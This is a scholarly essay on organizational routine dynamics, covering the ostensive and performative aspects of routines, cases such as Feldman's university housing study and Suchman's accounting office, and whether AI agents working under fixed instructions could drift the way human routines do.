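# Ostensive and performative aspects of routines, and how repeated performance makes a routine drift

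## Organizational routines, AI agents and the question of drift

Organizational routines are recurring patterns of joint work, such as hiring staff, setting prices or handing patients over at the end of a shift. Firms, hospitals, universities and public offices get most things done through them. For most of the twentieth century, scholars treated routines as the part of an organization that stays the same. Since about 2000, researchers in a field called routine dynamics have argued that a routine can change just because people keep performing it, without a crisis or an order from above. This argument may now also apply to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps under standing written instructions.

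Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Routines as Things*, define routines as "recognizable, repetitive patterns of interdependent action carried out by multiple actors". This excludes a rescue that a team improvises once, which is not repetitive, and the work of ten clerks who each stamp their own pile of forms, which is not interdependent. "Recognizable" is the loosest term. Participants must be able to see this month's performance and last month's as the same routine, but the definition leaves open how much the two may differ.

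Feldman and Rafaeli (2002), in *Organizational Routines as Sources of Connections and Understandings*, use the example of an imaginary office manager hiring a computer programmer. She asks the accounting department how to budget for the post, learns from salary and benefits what she can offer, and arranges the advertising with public relations. Her assistant types the job description, perhaps after calling somebody in information systems. Someone screens the applications, someone else books the rooms, the interviewers compare notes, and one applicant gets an offer and the others are rejected. A second manager, after hearing from public relations what each kind of advertisement costs and brings in, may place two or three in local newspapers where the first chose a national one, but everyone involved would still call both processes hiring.

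A habit, by contrast, belongs to one person. Hodgson (2004) reports in *The Concept of a Routine* that scholars agree on this: "Individuals have habits; groups have routines." The accounting clerk may have a habit of checking the salary line first, and the assistant a habit of starting from last year's job description. The hiring routine needs both habits, but it is more than a habit that many people share. On Hodgson's account, one person's action cues another person's habit, and this chain of cues exists only at the level of the group. If someone new replaces the assistant, the routine may well be disrupted even though the clerk's habit is unchanged.

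A written procedure differs from a routine, although scholars long conflated the two, as Feldman, Pentland and colleagues note in *What Is Routine Dynamics?* A personnel handbook may require two interviewers for every candidate, but it does not ensure that two take part, and it leaves out most of what they know about reading a vague reference. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter make a similar point about landing an aeroplane in *Skills*, a chapter of their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They cite a description of the procedure that a reader could memorize in a few minutes, and the opinion of three psychologists that the reader probably still could not land. But they add that in emergencies, people have talked an untrained person through a landing by radio. How much words can convey therefore varies with the task and with how hard somebody tries to spell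 it out.

### Why routines looked stable

Frederick Taylor, in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), wanted managers to find the best way to do each task and hold workers to it. The Carnegie School, the group around Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert, developed a theory of why routines persist without such supervision. They wanted to explain what firms do by the processes inside them, starting from the fact that people have limited attention and cannot weigh every option each time.

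March and Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), described routines as performance programs, which are learned over time and fix the response to a defined stimulus. When an application arrives, for example, a clerk acknowledges it and opens a file without looking for alternatives, and has little to decide. Cyert and March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described standard operating procedures, whose reliability lets a firm cope with uncertainty. A firm that cannot predict its market can still rely on its departments to act much as they did last year. As Feldman and colleagues summarize both books, routines are useful in large part because they are stable.

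Nelson and Winter gave the idea of routines its most influential form. They used "routine" as a general term for the regular and predictable behaviour of firms.

The best-known comparison is with genes. Firms differ in their routines, some firms survive competition in the market, and their routines persist with them. The comparison works only if routines stay fairly constant, since a market can hardly select for a way of setting prices that changes every month. Nelson and Winter also treated routines as an organization's memory. They wrote that organizations "remember by doing", so the knowledge of how to hire is stored in repeated hiring. They also described routines as truces. The personnel office and the department heads may want different things from a new recruit, and the settled way of hiring is where they stopped fighting about it, so anyone who proposes a change risks restarting the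 fight.

This account rests on an analogy with individual skill. In *Skills*, Nelson and Winter describe a skill as a smooth sequence in which the end of each step triggers the next and the performer makes many small choices without noticing them. Their example is a typist who can rattle off "through" but has to slow down to type the same letters in reverse. They also compare skills to computer programs, which run as a unit, in order and automatically, and are often easier to restart than to resume after an interruption. Laboratory work later supplied a psychological basis for the analogy. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) connected routines with procedural memory, which holds how to do things rather than facts. It decays slowly, and people have trouble putting its contents into words. It makes performance fast and reliable, but people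 sometimes carry a practised sequence over into a situation that it does not fit.

Limited attention and the fear of reopening a quarrel are good explanations for why people seldom redesign a routine deliberately, but they do not show that the routine stays the same. The point about tacit knowledge (knowledge that people have but cannot fully state) may even suggest the opposite, since a group that cannot say exactly how it does something will have trouble noticing that it now does it a little differently. An example from Nelson and Winter gives this some support. Swimmers stay afloat largely by the way they breathe, and most of them do not know it. A swimming teacher who does not know it either can still notice and praise a pupil who happens to do better, and the pupil's technique improves although neither of them could state the rule that has changed.

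The older authors also accepted that routines change. Cyert and March allowed for adaptation and claimed only that many rules change slowly enough for a model of the firm to assume small changes in them. Nelson and Winter spoke of mutation. Levitt and March (1988) named two mechanisms by which direct experience changes routines. In trial and error, success makes an organization more likely to use a routine again and failure makes it less likely. In search, the organization picks a better routine from a pool of alternatives. They conceded that earlier work had left the process behind trial and error largely unspecified. Gersick and Hackman (1990), writing about habitual routines in groups, looked to disturbances and listed five occasions for change, including a failure, a novel situation and an outsider's intervention.

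These accounts mostly lack a description of how a routine might change in ordinary use, when nothing has failed and nobody has gone looking for a replacement. Nelson and Winter later partly addressed this gap. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), which they wrote with others, ties some important sources of change to routines themselves and to the effort that people put into performing them.

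### The puzzle that started routine dynamics

The field grew out of Martha Feldman's study of the housing department at a large American state university, where she wanted to find out what keeps routines from changing. She picked annual routines that involved many people because she expected those to be the most fixed, but most of them turned out to be changing substantially. In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Feldman (2000) recalls that people asked her how a routine could change, since a thing that changes would seem by definition not to be a routine.

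Administrators in the housing department deliberately reorganized some of these routines, including the hiring of student staff and the weekend when 10,000 students moved in. The older theory did not easily explain where the changes came from. Earlier writers would have looked for a crisis or a new technology, but Feldman traced the changes to the participants' own reactions to how the previous round had gone. She also found that one adjustment tended to lead to the next, so the routine did not obviously settle into a new stable state.

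Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, turned this observation into a theory by distinguishing a routine's ostensive aspect, the routine in principle, from its performative aspect, the routine in practice. On this view, how stable a routine appears depends partly on the observer's vantage point. Feldman and colleagues wrote in 2016 that routines look most stable to someone who watches them briefly and from a distance. This is a fair warning about method, but it does not show that every routine is changing. Some routines that look stable from a distance may be just as stable up close.

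### How an AI agent is run

An AI agent has a language model at its core, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training sets the numbers inside this function, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them, so the same model handles the first request and the thousandth. To turn the model into an agent, developers put a program around it that supplies the current task and a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for the job. The model then produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or send an e-mail. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the earlier text, and calls the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the task is done or the program stops it. One such execution, from a fresh start to its end, is a run,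 and all the text the model has before it at a given step is its context. During a run the system prompt normally stays the same while the rest of the context grows, so after some hours a page of instructions may be followed by hundreds of pages of the agent's own output and tool results.

In the simplest arrangement, the program discards the context when a run ends, and the next run starts from the same weights and system prompt. Two runs on the same task can still differ, because the program usually draws each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. Many agents also have a persistent memory of notes, files or stored examples that they write in one run and read in later ones. What happened on Monday can then affect what the agent does on Tuesday, even though nobody has changed the weights or the prompt.

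Suppose a firm hands the first screening of job applications to an agent of this kind. The system prompt lists five requirements and tells the agent to invite strong candidates. It does not define "strong" or explain what to do with an applicant who easily meets four requirements but misses the fifth. Nelson and Winter wrote of human learners that "language can communicate a framework, but a great deal of filling-in remains", and the agent has to do the same filling-in. The older authors likened routines to computer programs to emphasize how fixed they are, but an AI agent is software that works from instructions in ordinary language, which it can carry out in more than one way.

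That room may or may not allow drift, a gradual change in the pattern that no one decided on as a whole. Hodgson describes a firm in which everybody works from nine to five. Its routines persist overnight as a capacity in people who will come back in the morning and work together again. Those people also remember the previous day, including the awkward interview and the shortcut that worked. An agent without persistent memory carries no such memories into its next run. Its capacity to do the job lies in the weights and the prompt, which the day's work has not changed. Such an agent could therefore apparently repeat its task ten thousand times with plenty of variation and no drift. The case is less clear for a very long run, in which the agent's earlier actions fill most of the model's context, and for an agent that keeps notes.

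The comparison is weaker for a single agent working alone, which is closer to a person with a skill than to a group with a routine. The definition of an organizational routine strictly applies only where several agents, or agents and people, depend on one another's actions. In both cases, we can still ask whether the way an agent carries out its instructions can drift even if the instructions never change, as routine dynamics holds that it does among people, and what would have to carry the change from one performance to the next.

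## The pattern, the performance and the written rule

Feldman and Pentland define the ostensive aspect as "the ideal or schematic form of a routine", or "the routine in principle". The performative aspect consists of "specific actions, by specific people, in specific places and times", which they also call "the routine in practice". When the office manager hires her programmer, the ostensive aspect is the general idea that she, the accounting clerk and the interviewers have of how hiring goes. The performative aspect includes the assistant's telephone call to information systems on one particular Tuesday. Feldman and Pentland hold that a routine needs both aspects to exist. Feldman and colleagues reprint the definitions in *What Is Routine Dynamics?* and regard this claim as the one that moved the field forward.

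Matsubayashi (2025), in *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics*, quotes a second wording from the same page of the 2003 paper, in which the performative aspect covers what people do "when they are engaged in an organizational routine". The added clause excludes unrelated actions, such as a call the assistant makes about lunch. To count a call as part of hiring, somebody must already recognize hiring, which requires the ostensive aspect. Feldman and Pentland accept this, writing that without the ostensive aspect "we cannot name or even see our patterns of activity", and without the performative aspect "nothing ever happens". The definitions are therefore a little circular. This does no harm in easy cases, but two observers who draw the boundary of hiring differently will also disagree about which actions belong to a performance of it, and the definitions don't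 settle which of them is right.

### Latour's distinction and its change of meaning

In philosophy, to define a word ostensively is to point at an example, as a parent might teach a child "red" by pointing at a tomato. The French sociologist Bruno Latour borrowed the word for an argument about power. Latour (1986), in *The power of associations*, contrasted two models of society. In the first, the ostensive model, social structure is given, so a sociologist can hope to find it and point to it. Powerful people in this model exert a power that they possess. According to Matsubayashi, Latour took this view to assume that people are parts of a larger society that limits what they do, and that they can supply information but cannot see the whole, so a sociologist with good methods has to filter out their opinions. In the second model, which Latour defended, society is "performed through everyone's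 efforts to define it", and power is the result of what many people do, so a chief's order reaches only as far as other people carry it.

Latour meant the ostensive and performative models as rivals, and he thought the ostensive one was wrong. Feldman kept close to this meaning when she first used the two terms, in her 2000 paper on the university housing department. There she wrote of ostensive routines and performative routines as separate things. Scholars create an ostensive routine when they turn what they study into an object, and such a routine "may be devoid of active thinking". Performative routines are the ones people carry out, and they always involve thought and feeling. Matsubayashi points out that an ostensive routine in this sense looks much like March and Simon's performance program. A researcher could presumably drop this kind of ostensive routine and lose only a poor theory.

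The 2003 paper rules this out, since it makes both aspects necessary to any routine. In Feldman and Pentland's account, participants also use the ostensive aspect themselves, interpret it and sometimes depart from it, whereas for Latour it was the sociologist's construct, which participants supposedly could not see. Their use of the word "ostensive" is also far from its sense of pointing, because nobody can point at an abstract, generalized idea.

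One difficulty remained after the move. Latour complained that people who use ostensive definitions mistake "what is glued for the glue", that is, they treat society as the cause of the actions that make it up. *Vers une géographie des associations hétérogènes* (Tollis, 2012) opens with Latour's best-known sentence on the point: "Society is not what holds us together, it is what is held together". Yet Feldman and Pentland wrote in 2003 that participants' subjective understanding is "the glue that binds the actions into the patterns". Feldman and colleagues reply that routine dynamics avoids the mistake Latour described, because it never separates the pattern from the performances or gives it priority over them. This seems only partly right about the 2003 paper. If understanding is the glue, then something other than the actions holds them together, and Feldman's later revisions read like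 an attempt to remove that glue.

### What each aspect does for the other

Feldman and Pentland name three uses of the ostensive aspect: guiding, accounting and referring. An assistant who has never hired a programmer can follow the general idea that hiring requires a job description, an advertisement and interviews, though she must still choose which newspaper to advertise in. Accounting means explaining oneself to others. If a director asks why the post has been empty for two months, the manager can answer that she is still interviewing, which explains the delay because both of them know that interviews come before offers. People refer to the pattern when they use the word "hiring" for many calls, forms and meetings.

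Performances in turn create, maintain and modify the pattern. Similar actions create a pattern only when somebody recognizes them as the same thing happening again. Continued performance maintains it, and Matsubayashi adds that the pattern disappears once people stop acting on it. Performances modify the pattern when participants depart from it and then include the departure in their idea of how the routine goes.

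The pattern is useful as a guide only if it bears some relation to what people can actually do. The other two uses don't require this, so a manager can explain a past hire to a director, or just talk about hiring, using a pattern that nobody has followed closely for years. People may therefore go on describing a routine in the old way long after they have changed how they perform it.

### Four neighbouring distinctions

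Feldman and Pentland describe the ostensive and performative aspects as closely related to structure and agency in the theory of the sociologist Anthony Giddens, in which people draw on social structure whenever they act and reproduce it by acting. They wanted separate terms because routines are repetitive, collective and interdependent, and these features mediate between structure and agency. Giddens's structure covers whole societies, while an ostensive aspect belongs to one task in one organization. Following the sociologists Mustafa Emirbayer and Ann Mische, Feldman and Pentland describe agency as an interplay of habit, imagination and judgment. Agency is therefore something that people have or exercise, whereas the performative aspect is the actions themselves. A clerk who stamps a form exactly as he did yesterday performs the routine while exercising rather little agency.

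A routine resembles a word in that use can change it. A word's meaning shifts as people use it, and Feldman and Pentland think that an odd performance can alter the routine. Performances also resemble what philosophers call tokens, such as the particular A's on a printed page, which are instances of a type, the letter A. This comparison may be less close, because smudging one A does not alter the letter.

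Pentland had also used language as a model in an earlier study with Rueter, *Organizational Routines as Grammars of Action* (1994), of a call centre for software customers, where the work did not look routine at all. As Matsubayashi recounts, they coded what the staff did and inferred a set of rules, which they called a grammar, to account for the sequences they saw. English grammar allows indefinitely many sentences and excludes others, and a grammar of support calls likewise allows many different calls while still giving them a recognizable form. This resembles the ostensive aspect in that one pattern covers many unlike performances. But Pentland and Rueter did not claim that the staff consulted the grammar they had inferred. A child can speak grammatically without any idea of grammar, and researchers later disputed whether someone can likewise perform a routine without any idea of it.

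Hodgson (2023), in *How stable routines can empower varied behaviors*, draws the fourth distinction, between a disposition and the behaviour that results from it, and objects to the whole approach. He argues that scholars should define routines as conditional dispositions or capacities. A disposition is a readiness to do something in certain circumstances, and it exists even when those circumstances do not arise. An interviewer who always probes gaps in a candidate's record will ask ten candidates ten different sets of questions, although her disposition stays the same. Hodgson thinks the supposed mismatch between static routines and varied behaviour comes mainly from definitions that equate routines with behaviour. He says such definitions also evade the mental states and social relations that give rise to the behaviour.

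This is a strong point against inferring from varied performances that a routine has changed. It is weaker against the claim that performing a routine can change it, because practice can alter dispositions too. After a few unpleasant interviews, the same interviewer may no longer be disposed to ask about gaps. Hodgson's vocabulary can describe this change. It also improves on the 2003 definitions by separating what a group is ready to do from what its members think they do.

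### The written rule as a third thing

Soon after 2003, researchers began to equate the ostensive aspect with the standard operating procedure. Pentland and Feldman rejected this in a 2005 paper, *Organizational routines as a unit of analysis*, with an example that Matsubayashi retells. A car dealership has a poster on its wall with the message that the customer is always right. A mechanic laughs and says management put it up. The poster is an artifact, a physical or written thing that represents or supports a routine. The mechanics' own view of how to deal with customers, which evidently differs from the poster's message, belongs to the ostensive aspect.

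The written rule, the pattern and the performance can all differ. A handbook page that requires two interviewers is an artifact. If everyone in the department assumes that one is enough, that assumption is part of the pattern. If three people interview a candidate one afternoon because the candidate is an old colleague, that interview is a performance. A researcher who reads only the handbook will describe a routine that people in the department neither have in mind nor carry out.

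Pentland and Feldman at first treated artifacts as important but external to the interplay of pattern and performance. This cleared up one confusion but created another. Feldman and colleagues admit that some readers concluded that people could perform routines without any artifacts. Luciana D'Adderio, an organization scholar who studies technology at work, brought artifacts back into the theory in 2011. Other researchers have since shown how forms and software shape performances, though an artifact can matter a great deal to a routine without being its ostensive aspect.

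### Hard cases

A written procedure that nobody follows is not a routine. Suppose a firm issues a ten-page procedure for returning laptops, but staff leave their old machines in a cupboard. The firm has an artifact but no performances of it. If people regularly leave laptops in the cupboard and a technician regularly clears it, that may well be a routine, and its ostensive aspect is the understanding that laptops go in the cupboard. The case is harder to classify if everyone has learned the official procedure and could recite it. They then share an abstract idea of how to return a laptop, which sounds like an ostensive aspect without a routine. The 2003 definitions exclude this, because an aspect has to be an aspect of something, but the idea is no different in kind from the one they would have if they followed the procedure.

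Feldman and colleagues also say that one would not typically call a pattern a routine if people in an organization had enacted it only once. They connect this with familiarity, because participants in a routine can draw on earlier occasions. They concede that familiarity is a matter of degree, and they don't say how many repetitions make a routine. A university that has just run its first move-in weekend from a detailed plan has the plan and only one performance of it. By the third or fourth year, most people would call the weekend a routine, even if the staff still do exactly what the original plan prescribed.

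Participants often understand the same routine differently. One interviewer may think an interview is meant to test the candidate, and another that it is meant to persuade the candidate to come. On Matsubayashi's reading, the 2003 paper allows for this, because the ostensive aspect includes participants' subjective understandings and need not be uniform. Feldman and colleagues give a sharper example, a Danish research laboratory whose directors worked around their university's hiring rules to get the kind of people they wanted. The same action was then part of two patterns, hiring for a university bureaucracy and hiring for a research laboratory. Trying to satisfy both eventually changed how the directors saw the laboratory's work.

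Allowing each person to have their own version of a routine makes drift harder to define. If five people have five versions, "the pattern has changed" might mean that all five versions changed, that the most influential person's version did, or only that somebody with an unusual version left. The definitions don't specify which, so an observer has to decide whose version counts, or describe the pattern as a spread of versions and look for changes in that spread.

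The fullest test comes from *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983), a study much older than the definitions. Suchman recorded conversations in the accounting office of a large corporation, which had a seven-step procedure for paying suppliers. The purchasing office issues an order in three copies, for the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office, which files its copy. The receiving department marks off the goods as they arrive and sends accounting a copy of the marked list. The supplier sends an invoice by post. A clerk matches the three documents, checks prices, quantities and tax, starts the payment, and files the papers behind a copy of the cheque. Routine dynamics scholars call the case "filing in triplicate".

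In the episode that Suchman analyses, an overdue invoice arrives for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The office's copy of the order is missing. The receiving department says all eight items have arrived, but the file of paid invoices shows payment only for items 3 and 8. Six items therefore seem to be unpaid, yet the supplier has said that this invoice is the last. The clerk and her supervisor search the files together until the clerk notices that the invoice for item 8 is a second page, with a tax charge that does not fit item 8 alone. The missing first page must have covered items 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the firm has already paid for them. The supervisor tells the clerk to ring the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for a copy of page one, so the office goes ahead with payment before its record is complete.

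None of the seven steps mentions searching for a missing page or bargaining with a supplier over the telephone. The procedure still helped the two people at the desk, who could tell that something was missing only because they knew that every delivery should have an invoice. They used the pattern to guide their search, and would later use it to account for the payment, with a file that looked as if the steps had happened in order. In Suchman's view, following the procedure consists of building an orderly record out of a disorderly case, so she insists that this is not fakery.

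The ostensive aspect is less obvious here. It could be the seven-step sequence, which describes the smooth case, or a looser idea that the office should pay what it owes and leave a file that shows why. The looser idea seems the better candidate, since it covers both smooth and troublesome orders and fits Suchman's account of what the staff cared about. She called her study preliminary, and one episode cannot show how often such searches happened. It does show that reconstructing a routine from records can be misleading. An auditor who tried to do this from the file of paid invoices would find the seven steps in good order and no trace of the search.

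### An idea, or a pattern one can point to

Most of these hard cases arise from an ambiguity in the 2003 definitions. The ostensive aspect could be an idea that participants have or a regularity in what they do, even one they have not noticed. Suppose the interviewers in a department nearly always choose the applicant a colleague recommended, but none of them would describe hiring this way. If the ostensive aspect is an idea, it excludes this preference, but if it is a regularity, the preference may be its most important part.

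According to Matsubayashi, Feldman's usage moved gradually from the first reading to the second. In 2004 she explained the housing department's changes with schemas, frameworks of thought that guide action, which played much the same role as the ostensive aspect. Her 2005 paper with Pentland excluded artifacts from the concept, and her 2011 study of the Danish laboratory with Claus Rerup excluded schemas as well. Matsubayashi remarks, with some justification, that a concept that was neither a procedure nor a schema had become hard to define. In 2012 Pentland, Feldman and two co-authors needed something definite for a computer simulation, so they represented the ostensive aspect as a history, a stock of past actions. By 2016 Feldman and colleagues were describing ostensive aspects as "enacted patterns", which the people who enact them "may or may not" put into words.

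Feldman supports the second reading with an analogy to the colour blue. Physicists can define blue by a range of wavelengths, but people learn it from blue things and can explain it by pointing to them. In the same way, she argues, a routine's ostensive aspect always consists of performances that one can point to. This reading returns "ostensive" to its old philosophical sense. It also directs researchers to performances they can observe, rather than to patterns that managers merely intend or prescribe.

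The comparison has a weakness familiar to students of ostensive definition. Wittgenstein, whose use of "ostensive" Feldman likens to her own, observed that a learner can always take a pointing gesture in more than one way. Someone who points at a blue cup might mean the colour, the shape or the cup. Performances are ambiguous in the same way. Ten hires that all began with an advertisement in the local paper fit the pattern "advertise locally" and the pattern "advertise where it is cheapest" equally well. If the local paper doubles its prices, the two patterns may lead to different choices, and nobody can tell from the ten hires alone which one the manager will follow. Feldman and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that both insiders and outsiders can divide the stream of action in many ways. What the manager does next depends on her idea of the pattern behind the earlier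 hires.

The first reading also has problems. Ideas are hard to observe, they differ between participants, and people often cannot state what they know how to do. Staff asked to describe a routine may well repeat the handbook. This reading can also lead to Latour's mistake, in which an abstract idea is treated as separate from the work and as its cause.

Feldman tried to avoid the dilemma in a 2016 book chapter, *Routines as Process*. She wrote that the term "ostensive" had given the impression of an entity that exists apart from action. She also rejected the view that the ostensive aspect was a form of cognition, as she had long rejected equating it with written procedures. She proposed the terms "performing" and "patterning" instead. Patterning is making and remaking a pattern through action, and performing is carrying out particular actions in light of that pattern. Feldman and colleagues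 connect these terms with a stronger kind of process theory, in which only processes exist and what look like things, such as routines, are convenient summaries of them. In the weaker kind, such things do exist and undergo processes.

Pentland reached a similar position through his search for methods to describe what people do. From the call centre study onwards, he had little use for concepts he could not measure. In 2007 he and Feldman proposed the narrative network. Its nodes are story fragments, each made up of an actor and an action, and its links join each fragment to those that may come next. Their example was buying an airline ticket, which a traveller can do in many ways. A researcher can use such a network to see what happens next without asking anyone what they have in mind. *From Actions to Paths to Patterning* (Goh and Pentland, 2019), a study of projects at a game company, then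 made the new verb measurable by defining patterning as the formation of new paths in such a network and the dissolution of old ones.

In a review published as a University of Tokyo discussion paper, Matsubayashi concludes that the ostensive aspect remains ambiguous after two decades. He or she finds that Feldman changed her interpretation substantially while Pentland focused on actions throughout, and that the 2016 chapter in effect rejected the 2003 definition. Matsubayashi also reports a complaint by the Japanese scholar Kei Yamashiro that the 2016 chapter does not specify who acts, so readers cannot tell an organization's routine from an individual's. The verdict on ambiguity seems fair, but the claim of rejection goes somewhat too far as a description of the field. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, which Feldman and Pentland wrote with others after 2016, still presents the ostensive and performative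 aspects alongside performing and patterning. Matsubayashi also finds that most of the recent studies surveyed still cite the 2003 definition.

### Where a pattern can reside

The choice of reading matters in practice, because a pattern can shape the next performance only if something carries it from one performance to the next. Performances may be far apart. The students at Feldman's university moved in on one weekend a year, and nobody performed that routine for most of the other fifty-one weeks.

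If the ostensive aspect is an idea, it resides in the participants' memories. It will then probably exist in several versions, and some of it will be lost when an experienced administrator retires. A newcomer has to form her own idea from what she sees, hears and reads, and it may differ from her predecessor's. Hodgson's dispositions also reside in people, but more in their readiness to act and the relations between them than in anything they could describe. In both views, the handbook is not part of the pattern. People can use it to form or refresh their ideas, and it may outlast them all, but it is not a routine without people to perform it.

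If the ostensive aspect is an enacted pattern or a history, it could be located in many more places. Past performances leave traces in memories, old files, calendars and computer logs. Any of these traces might carry the pattern if it affects what people do next; otherwise it is only evidence. A researcher can extract a network of typical paths from a hospital's logs, and the network may describe the pattern better than any nurse could, but it affects what people do on the ward only if someone there consults it. Traces are also incomplete. The paid file in Suchman's accounting office records the seven steps but not the search, so a new clerk who learned the job from the file alone would learn a different routine from the one her colleagues perform.

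In the strictest version of patterning, a pattern exists only while people are making it and is not stored anywhere in between. This view fits a hospital ward, where shifts hand over several times a day and the patterning hardly stops. It fits the annual move-in less well. When the administrators start again after eleven months, they do not invent the weekend from nothing, so whatever lets them resume must have lasted in some form, whether as memory, readiness or written records.

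## How performing a routine can change its pattern

Feldman first interviewed 20 people at the university's housing department, for about an hour each, about their jobs and how they did them. Members of the department then picked out five routines for her: budgeting for the upkeep of the buildings, hiring student staff, training them, moving students in at the start of the year, and closing the halls at the end of it. She followed these routines for four years and spent about 1,750 hours watching, talking and taking part. She attended every relevant meeting she could and shadowed four supervisors and three of their subordinates. In the last year, she also taught a class that was part of the hiring routine and collected 10,000 e-mails.

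Most of her observations come from Residential Life, the unit responsible for order and community in the halls. A few central administrators ran it. Under them were building directors, who usually managed one hall each, and about 350 students who lived in the halls as staff. The professionals saw the halls as places where young people learn to live away from their parents, which is partly why they avoided the word "dormitory". Their view of the job explains some changes that a wish to save money would not.

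### Three changes in the halls

At the end of each year, resident staff inspected the rooms so that the department could charge for any damage. The staff had exams of their own and the students left at unpredictable times, so the inspection often took place after the student had left. The building directors had no trouble collecting the money, but they disliked this arrangement because parents paid too readily. A director would often deal only with the father's secretary, and a student who had broken a mirror, for example, never had to answer for it.

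One director's remedy was an inventory of the room and the condition of its furniture, which the residents and a member of staff filled in at the start of the year. Before anyone moved out, they went through the list again, ideally with both roommates, and settled what had deteriorated and who would pay. Other directors began to use the inventory in the second year of Feldman's observations, and by the end of the fourth year all of them did. Feldman mentions no order to adopt it. The inventory was a less efficient way to recover costs, because it took more people and required meetings in the busiest weeks of the term. The directors preferred it because it let them act as educators.

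The move-in weekend was a much larger operation, lasting three days and involving a dozen halls, each handling arrivals in its own way. Some families sat in traffic for more than an hour, and the bad feeling often lasted well after they had unpacked. A central administrator then took over and worked out a new system with the city police. The streets in front of the halls became one-way, and the city diverted unrelated traffic. Each family had thirty minutes to unload, with help from students with trolleys, before moving the car to a satellite car park. The local newspaper called it a "Smooth Move".

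Once the cars were moving, the staff turned to other obstructions. Traders had started selling carpet remnants in the lobbies and just outside the doors, blocking the way in. Housing found them a separate site after negotiating who could sell there and on what terms. Then one year the athletic department, without telling Housing, scheduled the first home football game for the Saturday before Labor Day, when students normally began to arrive. The stadium always sold out, and the city would not agree to rearrange its traffic on a game day. Opening the halls after the game would leave students no time to register before classes, but opening them before it would leave 10,000 students with almost nothing to do for about a week. Housing completed nearly all of the move before the weekend and organized activities to fill the gap.

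The hiring routine also began as a separate process in each hall. Students who wanted to work as resident staff applied to every hall that interested them and might receive several rejections and several offers. Nearly everyone thought this was wasteful, so a central administrator redesigned it. Applicants now attended an information meeting, visited three halls and ranked them, and attended two class sessions where current staff scored them in group exercises. Those who scored high enough interviewed at the halls they had chosen. The building directors then met, compared their lists and agreed on who would hire whom, so that nobody received more than one offer.

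Because every applicant had passed the same screening, the new staff were much more alike than their predecessors. Administrators welcomed this because they could now train one person from each hall as a specialist in, say, eating disorders or alcohol and drug abuse, with an outside expert to advise the group. That would have been much harder with an unevenly qualified staff. The building directors saw the change as a loss, since they wanted teams whose members differed from one another as much as the residents did. Early in Feldman's fieldwork, one hall had knowingly hired a keen partygoer, partly because he might get on with residents whom the other staff had trouble reaching.

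The two groups had agreed about efficiency, and the directors had given the redesign nearly total support. The groups disagreed only when they saw its results, which affected much more than hiring. Before there were specialists, a building director who heard of a suspected case of bulimia held meetings so that her staff could inform and support each other. In a later case, a staff member went to the hall's specialist, who went to the outside expert. The building director found out only at the end of the year, when the resident would not move out. The redesign had not reduced the directors' workload either, and they started to bypass the official hiring process to get more varied teams.

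### Repairing, expanding and striving

Feldman distinguishes three ways participants responded to the outcomes of earlier rounds. If a routine fails to produce what people intended, or produces something they did not want, they can repair it. If an outcome gives them a new resource or opportunity, they can expand the routine to use it, as the administrators did when they used a uniform staff as the basis for specialist training. If an outcome falls short of their ideals, even though they may have intended it, they can strive to do better. A single change can combine these responses. For example, the damage inventory repaired a routine that had turned directors into bill collectors, and it also brought the job closer to what they thought it should be.

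Repairing can end once a routine produces the result people wanted, because they have no further reason to alter it. Ordinary trial and error then leads to a stable way of working. Feldman holds that expanding and striving can continue indefinitely because they change the standard by which people judge the routine. A teacher who has improved, for example, can try to improve further. In Feldman's own material, moving a few carpet sellers out of the lobbies would have made no sense while cars stood still for an hour, but it was the obvious next improvement once traffic was flowing. When the football fixture threatened the new arrangements, the staff worked hard to defend a standard that hadn't existed a few years earlier.

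To explain why people don't settle into a fixed pattern, Feldman draws on the social theorist William Sewell's argument that people can transfer a way of doing things from one setting to another, and that the same resource can mean different things to different people. After Housing brought the city police into its plans, for example, it could approach the athletic department in a similar way, and it also brought outside experts into staff training. Administrators saw a uniform staff as a resource while directors saw it as a problem, so each group's response gave the other something new to react to.

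This is convincing as an account of the move-in weekend, but "indefinitely" is harder to accept. Feldman defines striving as an attempt at something difficult or impossible to attain, so it has no finishing point, but people can still give it up. They may have stopped striving in the damage routine. The new inventory meetings created chances to educate students further, but as far as Feldman knew, nobody had used the meetings beyond their original purpose. Four years of observation also cover only a few rounds of an annual routine, which is little evidence about whether a process ever stops.

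### The argument in four steps

In 2003, Feldman and Pentland extended the explanation from one housing department to routines in general. They argued that the relation between the pattern and its performances continually gives participants the opportunity to vary a routine, select among the variations and retain some of them. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A pattern never fully specifies the actions that carry it out.
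2. Performances therefore vary with circumstances.
3. Participants keep some of these variations as part of how the routine is done.
4. The altered pattern guides the next performance.

**Therefore:** a routine can change cumulatively without an outside cause.

Feldman and Pentland apply the evolutionary terms variation, selection and retention within a single routine, where the participants do the selecting. Nelson and Winter had earlier attributed selection to the market.

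The comparison with biology is looser at this scale. Genetic mutations arise whether or not they will be useful, but the building director designed the inventory to solve a problem, and so had already done some of the selecting before anyone tried it. Deliberate variation can presumably change a routine faster than random variation would. Because people design these changes, the evolutionary terms mainly name the stages of the process, and most of the explanation has to come from what people wanted and were able to do.

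### What the pattern leaves open

A general pattern leaves some decisions to the people who carry it out. If staff are supposed to inspect a room with both roommates present, they still have to decide what to do when one of them left the day before. A rule for that case would raise further cases that it didn't settle. The economist Massimo Egidi, whom Feldman quotes, observed that purely routinized collective behaviour would require a huge set of rules to cover every contingency. This is true whether the pattern is an idea that people have or a regularity in what they have done, since neither fully determines what to do in the next case.

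The argument is convincing only if the pattern leaves open something that affects the result or that somebody cares about, rather than a trivial choice such as which pen the staff member uses to fill in the inventory. Feldman thinks people with little discretion are unlikely to produce changes like those in Housing, although she adds that Roy's 1959 research found much more discretion in such jobs than one might expect.

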